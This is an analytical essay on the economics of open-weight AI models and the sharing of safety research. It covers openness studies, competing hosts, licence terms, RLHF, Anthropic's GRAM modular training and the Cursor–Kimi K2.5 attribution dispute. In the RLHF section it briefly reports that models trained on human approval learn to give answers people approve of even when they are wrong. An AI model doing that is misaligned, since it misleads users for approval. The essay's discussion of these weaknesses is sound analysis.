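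In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to measure the commercial motives. They scored 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI for openness on six features, including the licence and what the developer disclosed about training data. They estimate that the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its cost. They attribute the rest to future benefits, because developers can learn from what others build and use it to improve their next model. In their data, a model with 100 more downstream developers was followed by a successor that scored about 0.05 higher on a quality scale from 0 to 1.

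The split between present and future benefits is much less certain than it sounds, because Jamison and Yu had no direct measure of the cost of openness. They inferred it from the developers' choices, assuming that each developer had chosen the most profitable degree of openness. If present revenue doesn't justify a choice, this method attributes the gap to future benefits, even if the developer acted out of principle or made a mistake.

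Jamison and Yu also began their calculation by assuming that each extra adopter was worth 2.5 units to the developer, but they ended with an estimate of 0.03. They report that repeating the calculation with the new value gives unstable results. Every model in their sample had downloadable weights, so the study compares more open releases with less open ones and cannot show why a developer would keep its weights private.

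Theoretical work suggests that a developer becomes less willing to release weights as its models improve. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, consider a developer whose model another company adapts for a particular use. The developer gains reputation from an open release and a share of the revenue from a closed one. If its model is weak, the developer may prefer to be partly open, because the other company's improvements make the model more valuable. If its model is strong, it can earn so much from subscriptions and licences that it prefers to close the model, even when openness would bring a good reputation. Google fits this pattern, since it releases weaker models openly and sells access to its best ones. Jamison and Yu likewise found less openness among models closer to the frontier.

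In this account, the developer closes its model because it now has something worth selling, not because free riders have hurt it.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, add competition from a later rival. Disclosing more makes a developer's model easier to adapt, but some of what it discloses also helps customers move to the rival's model. But the experience customers gain with the original model gives them a reason to stay.

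If this experience is worth little, the developer does best to open up fully, charge a high fee and accept that its customers will leave. If it is worth more, the developer restricts openness to keep them. If it is worth a great deal, the developer can lower its fee and open up again, though not completely. The same threat of competition can therefore lead to more or less openness, depending on what keeps customers from leaving. Because Xu and colleagues assume that customers always pay a licence fee, their model is better at explaining the fear of helping a rival than the effect of unpaid use.

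### What competing hosts do to the price

Hosting companies are the clearest case of businesses that earn money from a model while competing directly with its developer. According to a July 2026 article in the Hindustan Times, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18, or 36% less. Customers can easily switch hosts. Alderson notes in a personal blog post, *Open weights are quietly closing up*, that OpenRouter can automatically send a customer's request to the cheapest or most available host.

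This must limit what DeepSeek can charge, but the outside hosts' sales are not a measure of what it has lost. Some of their customers would not have paid DeepSeek's price, and others have data too sensitive to send to its servers. Calculating the loss would require knowing what all these customers would have done if DeepSeek had kept the weights private. Even a large loss would not settle Lemley's question, which is whether DeepSeek can still cover its costs.

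Moonshot has tried to make large hosts pay. Its licence for Kimi K3 requires a model-as-a-service business to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if the business and its affiliates take in more than $20 million a year. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about model licences, found that OpenRouter offered K3 from seven providers on the day Moonshot released the weights. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

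The licence may have stopped hosts from undercutting Moonshot, but there are other possible explanations. K3 needs far more hardware than most models, so fewer companies can compete to host it. Prices on the first day also may not last. Willison does not say what, if anything, the hosts had agreed to pay.

### The precedent of Elasticsearch and Redis

Software companies faced a similar choice before AI developers did. In 2021, the company behind the search engine Elasticsearch replaced the software's open-source licence with more restrictive terms. Haese and Peukert report in the University of Chicago publication *ProMarket* that the change split the community and led others to build alternative versions. The database company Redis later gave up its open-source licence too.

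The explanation most favourable to the conventional view is that both companies acted because cloud providers were selling their software as a service without paying them. If so, unpaid use changed the terms on which the companies shared their code, but they kept producing software.

The restrictions also did not last. Willison recounts that Elasticsearch returned to an open-source licence in 2024 and Redis in May 2025. Both chose the AGPL, a copyleft licence that requires anyone who runs a modified version as an online service to offer its users the source code. Redis also moved several features, including a search engine, into its main product under the AGPL.

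The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, quoted by Willison, said that his colleagues were already discussing the AGPL when he rejoined Redis, and that he badly wanted his new code to be open source. Willison had expected to use that code only rarely because of the old licence. It is unclear how much losing such users mattered to the company. Elasticsearch's restrictions may also have become less valuable once other companies had alternative versions to sell.

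Companies that profit from open code sometimes give a lot back. Microsoft built its Edge browser on Chromium, which Google had released as open source. Haese and Peukert found that Microsoft's arrival coincided with many new contributors and a sharp rise in the number of security flaws reported and fixed. They also examined 13,740 open-source AI projects on GitHub. After a company began contributing to a project, contributions from other outsiders rose and stayed higher over the following year. However, the companies may have chosen projects that were already growing, and because they all contributed, this finding does not show what happens when a company uses code without giving anything back.

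AI developers may find it easier to close their models than Elastic and Redis found it to restrict their code. Outside programmers can contribute improvements directly to an open-source product, whereas people who fine-tune a model usually make a separate derivative. A developer that closes its next model therefore loses feedback and goodwill, but not contributors to the model itself. Outsiders are also less able to continue development on their own, since they can keep using the old weights but few can afford to train a successor.

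### Have unpaid users caused developers to close their models?

Several developers have become less open since 2025. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 through its own apps and a paid service, without downloadable weights, although it still releases weights for some other models. Alderson reports that Alibaba increasingly offers new models through its own service first, and some versions only there. In December 2025, Mistral barred companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue from using Devstral 2, its larger coding model, under the standard licence, but it released the smaller version under Apache 2.0.

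Others have become more open. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 in August 2025, while keeping its best models closed. Alderson notes that DeepSeek has made its licences more permissive, but he still thinks the general trend is towards restriction, partly because of the cost of training.

None of this proves that unpaid use caused the closures. In 2024, Meta said that selling access to models was not its business, so outside hosts were not then taking sales it hoped to make. It has since begun to sell access, and a company that wants to sell a model has a reason to keep the weights private whether or not anyone took advantage of its earlier releases. Alibaba has a cloud business to protect, but its best models have also come closer to the frontier, where Qiu and colleagues would expect it to become less open anyway. Governments may also reduce openness. According to the *Hindustan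 Times* article, China is reportedly considering limits on foreigners' access to its technology, possibly including downloads of open-weight models. Labs have other reasons to withhold safety research, such as keeping details of an attack from people who might use it.

Better evidence would show that a developer would have released a model if its users had paid, or that similar developers stopped releasing weights sooner when they faced more competition from hosts. Moonshot's licence comes closest, because it singles out large hosting businesses, which shows that Moonshot cared about what they earned from its work. But Moonshot responded by asking them for an agreement, and still released the weights. DeepSeek also competes with hosts that undercut it, yet it has relaxed its terms.

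## Is using another lab's safety research free riding, or the reason it was published?

A company that hosts DeepSeek's models at a lower price may take customers from DeepSeek, but a lab that publishes a way to make models safer can often gain when a rival uses it. If a rival's model helps an attacker break into a hospital's computers, the attack may harm people who aren't the rival's customers, and governments may respond with rules for the whole industry. A lab that publishes its method to prevent this wants rivals to use it, even if they don't pay.

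Suppose a lab would lose 100 if a rival had a serious accident, and publishing a safety method would cut the chance of one from 5% to 3%. The lab gains 2 on average from publishing, even if the rival gives nothing back. If the method also improves the rival's product and takes sales worth 1 from the lab, publishing is still worthwhile. If it takes sales worth 5, the lab does better to keep the method private, even though publishing it would make the public safer. The earlier example assumed that the five labs always lose something when a rival reads their work, which is too pessimistic for this kind of research.

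### Why safety work may be easier to share than capability work

Labs seem to have more reason to share safety research than research on capabilities, meaning the tasks a model can do. When ChatGPT fails to solve a customer's problem, Anthropic can show that Claude solves it, and the customer may switch. It is much harder for Anthropic to show that Claude is less likely to have a serious safety failure, because such failures are rare. If a customer's ChatGPT agent does something alarming, the customer may give up on AI agents altogether, and Anthropic loses a possible sale too. Customers may also not recover from a serious safety failure the way they can from a wrong answer, by trying another model.

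The same reasoning implies that labs will do too little safety research, because much of the benefit goes to competitors and the public. Labs could therefore share their results freely and still produce far fewer of them than everyone would like.

The argument is weaker for failures that people can easily trace to one company. When xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, few customers would have held it against Claude. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, describes a growing number of wrongful-death suits against particular companies, including OpenAI and Google. Some safety work also improves the product in ways customers notice. A model that refuses dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones is more useful, so a lab that knows how to train one has a commercial reason to keep the method secret.

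Regulation is a better example of a burden that labs share. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026, citing national security, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Officials were responding to concerns about what the models could do, not to an accident. Even so, each lab has reason to care what the government thinks of its competitors' models.

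### Labs that publish little safety research

A lab could adopt every safety method its competitors publish while spending its own research budget on capabilities. The Future of Life Institute counts the safety research nine companies published from 2023 to 31 May 2026.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
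| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three companies produced 114 of the 127 publications, about 90%. The count covers technical work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm, such as studying a model's internals or testing it for dangerous abilities. It leaves out the model cards that companies publish with new models, and papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the list up to July 2025 for his project AI Lab Watch. The institute extended it and added the last five companies in the table.

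A company can do safety work without appearing in this count. Z.ai told the institute that its safety team has more than ten technical staff, who work on problems such as stopping users from getting around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek has no publications on the list, but it releases its models' weights and even copies saved partway through training, which outside researchers can study. The count also gives a minor paper the same weight as a major one.

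A broader definition gives much larger numbers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities. It found that the companies' research increasingly concentrates on work done before a model's release, such as alignment (making models behave as intended), testing and evaluation. This limits what others can learn from the companies' papers, because a company with millions of users is unusually well placed to learn what goes wrong after release.

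Staff numbers are another possible measure of effort. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. That would be a small workforce, but its size doesn't show which company depends on which.

None of these measures records how much safety research a company uses, so they can't identify free riders. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model provides some direct evidence. It describes a final stage of training that uses people's preferences to make the model more helpful and less harmful, an approach that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had developed. DeepSeek therefore free rode on their research in the economist's sense. But the researchers had published it without asking readers to contribute anything, so DeepSeek did not treat them unfairly on the accounts of fair play discussed earlier.

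If a lab could do useful safety research but relies on published work instead, the research it could have contributed may go undone. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay by a participant in the MATS research training programme, considers whether secrecy might help by forcing every lab to build its own safety team. A lab's own researchers might understand a method better than people who copied it from a paper, and money spent on them would not go to capabilities. But several labs would then pay for the same experiments, and a lab that refused to pay would release a less safe model. The essay argues that secrecy does more harm than good, which seems right for methods that a competent engineer can apply from a good description.

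### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Another complaint is that labs adopt safety research mainly to improve their products. The most famous example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to teach systems goals that are hard to write down as a formula, because a system that pursues a badly written goal can do things its designers didn't want. In one experiment, a person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A second program, called a reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the robot then practised to earn high scores from it. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour.

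The reward model gives each option a score. If two options have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b*)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions match the choices people made.

OpenAI later used the technique to make language models follow instructions. For the 2022 InstructGPT paper, Long Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate and then ranked its answers. Evaluators preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Applying the method to the full-sized model took less than 2% of the computing power of GPT-3's original training. OpenAI used nearly the same method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

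*On closed-door AI safety research* gives the critics' main argument, which is that RLHF made chatbots possible and chatbots made labs profitable, leading to more capabilities research. If so, a safety technique helped speed up AI development, which some people fear is moving too fast to control.

Christiano defended the research in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He argued that RLHF was the simplest method with a reasonable chance of working, and that researchers had to try it before studying harder problems, such as supervising a model on tasks people cannot judge. He also thought it had done little to speed up AI, because companies could have got much of the same benefit by training models to imitate good answers, and someone would soon have developed RLHF anyway. Without it, he argued, people would have underestimated language models for longer and then faced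 a more sudden change.

The InstructGPT results partly support Christiano's claim that RLHF made little difference to the pace of AI, because models that had only imitated the contractors' answers were already much better than GPT-3. However, evaluators liked the models even more after RLHF. The comparison also cannot show how much later ChatGPT would have appeared without RLHF, or how much investment a slightly worse chatbot would have attracted. Christiano's claim is plausible, but nobody can observe how AI would have developed without RLHF.

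Other critics doubt that RLHF makes models safe enough. Stephen Casper and colleagues reviewed its weaknesses in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). One is that a model learns to produce answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers. A company could therefore get a more pleasant product without solving the problem the research was meant to address.

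These criticisms are mostly about harm to the public and have little to do with free riding. OpenAI had the first great commercial success with RLHF, but it had also helped invent the method. Google has a better case that publication hurt it, since its lab DeepMind co-wrote the 2017 paper and ChatGPT then became a serious competitor. But DeepMind published the method knowing that OpenAI could use it, and did not restrict its use to safety. Anyone who objects to a company using RLHF only to attract customers needs to explain what harm this does, because the company broke no condition of publication.

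### Safety research that other people pay for

Universities, charities and governments also pay for research that AI companies can use. In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published direct preference optimisation, a way to train a language model on people's comparisons of answers without a separate reward model. Meta used it to train Llama 3 and didn't have to develop the method itself. Like RLHF, the method can make a model safer or just more appealing, depending on which answers people are asked to prefer.

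Whether charity-funded safety research subsidizes an AI lab depends on what the lab would have done without it. Suppose a charity spends $1 million on a safety study. If a lab would otherwise have paid for the same study, the charity has saved that lab $1 million without making its models safer. Other labs may still benefit if that lab would have kept the results private. If no lab would have done the study, all the resulting safety gains are due to the charity. A charity can therefore improve safety more with the same money by funding work that labs are likely to neglect, such as research that mostly benefits their competitors or the public.

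Some labs pay for outside research. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI committed $7.5 million in 2026 to a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute created for independent research. It also says Google DeepMind has a research fund of $5 million to $15 million a year, but its source is a third-party website on grants. Anthropic funds and mentors visiting researchers for four months, and staff from all three labs mentor MATS participants. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer researchers free use of their models, usually worth up to $1,000. The Future of Life Institute found no comparable funding or mentoring programme at the other six companies, although four of them release weights that researchers can examine without asking permission.

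Some safety research should not depend on the labs' money, even though the labs benefit from it. A researcher whose next grant comes from Anthropic may hesitate to publish a serious flaw in Claude, and readers may not trust a study that finds none. Labs can reduce this problem by paying for independent work through a fund they don't control, as OpenAI did in the British case. Researchers still need access to closed models, however, and Anthropic limits deeper access to a few partners who test models before release.

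### Why labs keep some safety research private

*On closed-door AI safety research* lists several reasons why a lab's managers might hold back useful results. Business customers may pay more for the only model with a reputation for safety. A lab may expect stricter laws and want to be the first able to comply. It may also wait to publish until the public cares more about safety and the announcement would earn it more credit. Some results are embarrassing, such as a safety technique that works but costs too much, because publishing it invites people to ask why the lab does not use it. A paper that reveals a problem without a solution is also hard to get past a nervous communications department.

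Other reasons for not publishing are more innocent, or even responsible. Writing a good paper takes time, and a series of small engineering improvements may not seem worth the effort. A lab should not explain how to defeat safeguards that are still in use. Publishing results that help competitors build more capable models may also increase danger, although a lab that keeps them private can still use them itself. The essay adds that early findings can cause false alarms, and that models trained on published accounts of AI misbehaviour might learn to misbehave. According to the essay, innocent explanations probably account for most unpublished safety work.

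People who have worked at OpenAI disagree about how much safety work it withholds. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of it was unpublished, referring mainly to work on practical problems such as abuse and self-harm. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI had published most of its work relevant to existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), though he admitted that he might be better than most at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance to publishing work that drew attention to such risks. According to one essay, two Anthropic researchers said their company leans towards publishing safety work, even at some commercial cost, but does not publish everything.

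Google DeepMind's publication restrictions are the best known. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that the company had made research harder to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The rules included a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said that the company had held back work showing Google's models to be weaker than others and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Users of OpenAI's models would have had good reason to want the research on those weaknesses.

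The restrictions applied to generative AI research in general, so it isn't clear how much safety work they stopped. The institute's list has 11 DeepMind publications for 2024, 9 for 2025, and 7 for the first five months of 2026. These numbers don't suggest a lasting fall, but they are small, a different group was keeping the list by the end, and a count of papers can't show what the papers left out. Google researchers have also asked for release from confidentiality agreements, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, so publishing technical papers evidently had not given them enough freedom to talk about risks.

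New laws have made one commercial reason for secrecy more realistic. California and New York now have laws that require large developers to publish safety plans and information about their models. A lab with a private method for meeting such rules cheaply has an advantage over one without it. Developers' own policies also allow some secrecy. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's safety framework allows it to remove proprietary information from its public summaries, and Meta's allows it to remove trade secrets.

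A 2025 study of self-driving cars by Sandhaus and colleagues, which the essay discusses, found that people at car companies treated knowledge about crashes as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share it. One called data "the new gold". Buyers value cars that crash less, and regulators can keep unsafe ones off the road, so safety knowledge has obvious commercial value. If customers and governments start to judge AI models on safety in the same way, labs may become less willing to share their safety research.

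Labs can also share results with each other privately. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The public description of the agreement does not mention methods for fixing the problems. Private exchange may be safer for details that would help attackers, but it leaves out smaller companies and outside researchers, who may need the same information.

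### Does safety research slow only the careful labs?

Some people think published safety research could make matters worse if no law requires companies to use it. Careful labs would adopt each new test and safeguard, which would delay their releases. Reckless labs would ignore the research and move ahead. Their better models would bring them more investment and help them build the next generation faster, until the least careful companies led the industry. The problem would be too little free riding, because the reckless labs wouldn't use the published methods.

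Some evidence suggests that careful labs feel this pressure. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to unilaterally stop development if their models became too dangerous, in some cases by making the promises depend on what competitors do. A lab that didn't expect caution to put it at a disadvantage would have had less reason to change its promise.

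So far, however, the careful labs have not fallen behind. The institute gives its three highest safety grades to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which also build many of the most capable models, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral get failing grades. This counts against the claim that companies that do more about safety must soon lose to those that do less. It doesn't prove that caution never holds a lab back, since a rich company can afford both better models and a larger safety team.

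Another flaw in the argument is the assumption that every safety method is a burden. RLHF needed little extra computing power and made models much easier to sell, so companies with very different attitudes to safety adopted it. Methods are a burden when they are expensive and customers don't notice the benefit, as with months of additional testing. Research can make these precautions cheaper. A careful lab that would otherwise have delayed a release, or trained several versions of a model, may then be able to move faster. Someone worried about reckless labs therefore has reason to work on cheaper safety methods as well as on laws that make everyone use them.

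### Modular training as a method for rivals

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic and the American company AE Studio, describes GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method for keeping dangerous knowledge in removable parts of a model. A vetted laboratory could use a version with advanced virology knowledge, while everyone else got a version without it. A company could already do this by training two models on different data, but GRAM is meant to cost less, since training a frontier model twice would be extremely expensive.

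GRAM adds a small group of extra weights, called a module, to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next word. This training always adjusts the module but only sometimes adjusts the general weights, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. When the model trains on ordinary text, a randomly chosen module is sometimes switched on too, so the general weights learn to work with or without it. Deleting the virology module afterwards removes much of what the model learned about virology. With four subjects, one training run gives 16 possible combinations of modules to keep or delete.

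In one test, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights on general text and four specialised subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Removing a subject's module worked about as well as never training on that subject. The removal also held up when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge with about half a million tokens of further training, whereas a method that suppresses knowledge after training mostly failed. GRAM needed one training run to produce five versions of the model, while filtering the data would have required five runs.

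Real training data is rarely labelled perfectly, so the researchers also removed the labels from half of their data. To measure how much knowledge of a deleted subject remained, they found the point in an ordinary model's training when it predicted text on that subject equally well. That point came 60% of the way through training for GRAM and 85% for filtering, so less knowledge survived with GRAM. A model can predict many of the words in a virology paper with only a general knowledge of English, so the 60% figure may overstate how much knowledge of the subject survived.

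GRAM is still far from ready for a frontier model. The largest model tested had 5 billion weights, and nobody knows whether later training, including RLHF, would spread dangerous knowledge back into the general weights. An attacker with more data and computing power could probably recover some of that knowledge. Some of it may also be too closely tied to useful knowledge to separate. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so.

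Anthropic's competitors can use GRAM, because Roland and colleagues released the code along with the paper. Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the dangerous modules before releasing a model's weights. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and mentioned the modular training research as a promising way to make open models safer. If DeepSeek or Alibaba applied GRAM to its next open model, Anthropic would face a free competitor that was easier to defend in public, but there would also be less of the misuse that Amodei fears.

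A rival could also make money from the modules by charging customers extra for a version with advanced cybersecurity knowledge. Anthropic could hardly object, since the paper proposes giving different customers different capabilities. Anthropic and AE Studio also drew on other people's work. GRAM combines ideas from several earlier papers, and its training data included public collections of web text and code. If they charged rivals for GRAM, that would raise the question of what they owed to earlier researchers.

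AE Studio wants the United States to use GRAM to build the world's most capable open-weight model and remove the model's dangerous capabilities before release. That goes well beyond what the experiments currently support. Developers would also have to choose GRAM before training, because they can't add it to a finished model. A company that sees no commercial benefit in removing virology may not bother, even though the method is free.

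## What does a company owe the developer whose released weights it builds on?

Researchers who publish a method such as GRAM rarely set conditions on its use, but released weights usually come with a licence. A company that builds on the weights owes the developer at least what the licence requires. In March 2026, the company behind the code editor Cursor released a model built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, without naming Kimi. People disagreed about whether the company had broken the licence and whether complying with it would have been enough.

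### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Cursor offers its customers models from Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with both, so it has good reason to want a model of its own. On 19 March it launched Composer 2, a model that only writes code, at a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.6. In the launch post, Cursor credited the improvement over earlier versions to "continued pretraining", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor did not say in the post whose model it had started with.

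A developer who posts as Fynn found out within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through his own server and reading the model's internal name, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" ("rl" stands for reinforcement learning). VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* adds that Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and quickly blocked it again.

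Moonshot's staff then ran their own tests. Yulun Du, a researcher there, wrote that he was almost certain Composer 2 was K2.5 with further training, and shocked that Cursor had neither respected the licence nor paid. The post later disappeared, but the Russian site vc.ru quotes it in *Cursor выпустил модель Composer 2*. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery, though in most accounts Fynn made it first.

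Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, soon confirmed that Composer 2 had started from an open model. He said that about a quarter of the computing power used to make it had gone into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. On 20 March, Moonshot congratulated Cursor from its official account and said it was proud to have provided the foundation. It added, in a message Willison reproduces, that Cursor used K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks as part of an "authorized commercial partnership". Aman Sanger, one of Cursor's founders, called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base of the next model.

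He kept the promise. Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May, and Cursor's own page for it names Kimi K2.5 as the starting point.

### How much of Composer 2 came from Moonshot?

If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor spent three times as much computing power on Composer 2 as Moonshot spent on the base. Cursor puts its own share of the computing power for Composer 2.5 at 85%, nearly six times what went into the base.

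The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this training. Cursor compared base models on its own code and on their knowledge of programming, and chose K2.5. It trained the model further on a large, mostly code dataset, then had it practise programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions, rewarding good solutions. Fireworks AI ran the copies of the model that attempted these tasks, on three or four computer clusters around the world.

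This was real work, but a share of computing power is a poor measure of what Cursor owed. It leaves out the data, salaries and failed experiments on both sides. Using it also assumes that the two stages are interchangeable, although Cursor could not have done its part without a strong model to start from. Cursor could perhaps have started from another model, in which case K2.5 was worth only its advantage over the next best choice. Nobody outside Cursor knows the size of that advantage.

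Cursor also used a smaller Qwen model to check that further training on code would improve the later practice stage. None of Qwen's weights ended up in Composer 2, so no licence for the weights could have required Cursor to mention Qwen in the product. The technical report mentions Qwen anyway, as is normal in research.

### Licence, credit and customers

Cursor could have wronged Moonshot by breaking the licence or failing to give credit, and it could have wronged its own customers by misleading them. These complaints need different evidence, and Moonshot can forgive only the wrongs done to it.

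Moonshot's licence for K2.5 requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in its interface, even if the product uses a modified version. Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* puts Cursor's revenue above $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, which is eight times the revenue threshold. Yet Cursor's interface showed only the name Composer 2, according to Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* (2026).

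This looks like a breach of the public licence, but a developer can agree different terms with a particular customer, and Moonshot's statement suggests that it had. Fireworks has described its technical work on Composer 2 but not the terms of the partnership. Moonshot may have excused Cursor from the display rule before the launch, or decided afterwards that a public quarrel with a prominent customer was not worth having. Du's complaint shows only that at least one Moonshot researcher did not know of an arrangement. His demand for payment had no basis in the public licence, which requires large companies to display a label but not to pay.

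Credit may be most of what a developer in Moonshot's position gets in return for releasing its weights. According to the newsletter Interconnected, Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company released the weights of later ones. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers began to use those models. A company that builds on Kimi and hides the fact deprives Moonshot of the publicity it sought by releasing the weights. Although Cursor deserves no thanks for it, the scandal probably brought Moonshot more publicity than a line in Cursor's launch post would have.

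Moonshot's approval settles most of its own complaint but cannot settle the customers'. Cursor had about 50,000 business customers, some of which may have rules about where their software comes from. Cursor ran the model through Fireworks, an American company, so using Composer 2 did not mean sending code to Moonshot. But a customer might still have wanted to test a Chinese model for security flaws before letting it edit important software.

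Few customers would have understood from the words "continued pretraining" that Composer 2 was built on an existing base model, though Cursor's defenders could say that the words hinted at one and that Cursor never claimed to have trained the model from scratch. Cursor let customers keep the wrong impression while it was raising money as a company that builds its own models. VentureBeat and The Decoder both suspect that this was why it kept quiet, though neither has direct evidence.

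A model's origin has since become a political matter as well. In November 2026, the American government was considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*. Cursor had told two congressional committees that it might stop using them. Such a rule would protect customers, but it could hurt the credited developer, since its purpose would be to discourage companies from relying on Chinese models.

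### What different licences require

The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the work if copies keep the copyright notice and the text of the licence. Apache 2.0 adds a few duties, such as marking changed files, and gives users a licence to the contributors' relevant patents. These duties apply when a company hands out copies, so a company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells only the model's answers has almost no duties under either licence.

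Moonshot closed part of this gap in July 2025, when it released Kimi K2 under the MIT licence with the display rule added, as reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*. K2.5's licence has the same rule, with K2.5 as the name to display. The K3 licence, published with the weights as Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, also requires large hosting businesses to reach a separate agreement.

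Other developers set different limits. Meta's licence for Llama 4 requires a company to ask for permission if it and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. Everyone else who offers a product built on Llama must display "Built with Llama". An early licence from MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has a similar naming rule. The clause that Willison quotes extends Mistral's ban on large companies using Devstral 2 to modified versions.

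Suppose a hosting company earns $30 million a year, or $2.5 million a month, by selling access to models. Another company makes a code editor that has two million users and earns $25 million a month. The second company runs the model on its own servers and offers it only inside the editor. Neither company has affiliates or a private agreement with the developer.

| Licence | Who faces extra conditions | Host earning $30 million a year | Editor earning $25 million a month |
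|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Nobody | Keep the notices in any copies it distributes | Same as the host |
| Apache 2.0 | Nobody | Keep the notices and mark changed files in any copies it distributes | Same as the host |
| Llama 4 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at release | Display "Built with Llama" and begin the name of any fine-tuned model it offers with "Llama" | Same as the host |
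| MiniMax (early licence) | Anyone who offers the model or a product that uses it | Display "Built with MiniMax AI" and begin the name of any fine-tuned model it offers with "MiniMax" | Same as the host |
| Kimi K2 and K2.5 | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Keep the notices | Display the model's name prominently |
| Kimi K3 | The same products, and hosts with over $20 million in revenue in 12 months | Reach an agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use | Display "Kimi K3" prominently |
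| Devstral 2 | Companies with over $20 million in revenue in the previous month | Keep the notices | No right to use the model without a separate licence |

Moonshot and Mistral have set nearly opposite terms. The host can use Devstral 2 freely but needs Moonshot's agreement to sell access to K3. The editor earns ten times as much as the host and could better afford to pay either developer. It can use K3 if it shows the model's name, but it cannot use Devstral 2. Moonshot seems most concerned about companies that sell what it sells, while Mistral's rule applies to large companies whatever they do with the model.

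The $20 million limit in K3's licence counts all the revenue of a company and its affiliates, including revenue unrelated to AI. If any of them runs a hosting business, the whole group needs an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. SpaceX bought Cursor's maker this year and also sells access to its own Grok models. If Cursor built its next model on K3, it would apparently need such an agreement, whereas an independent Cursor would have needed only to display the name.

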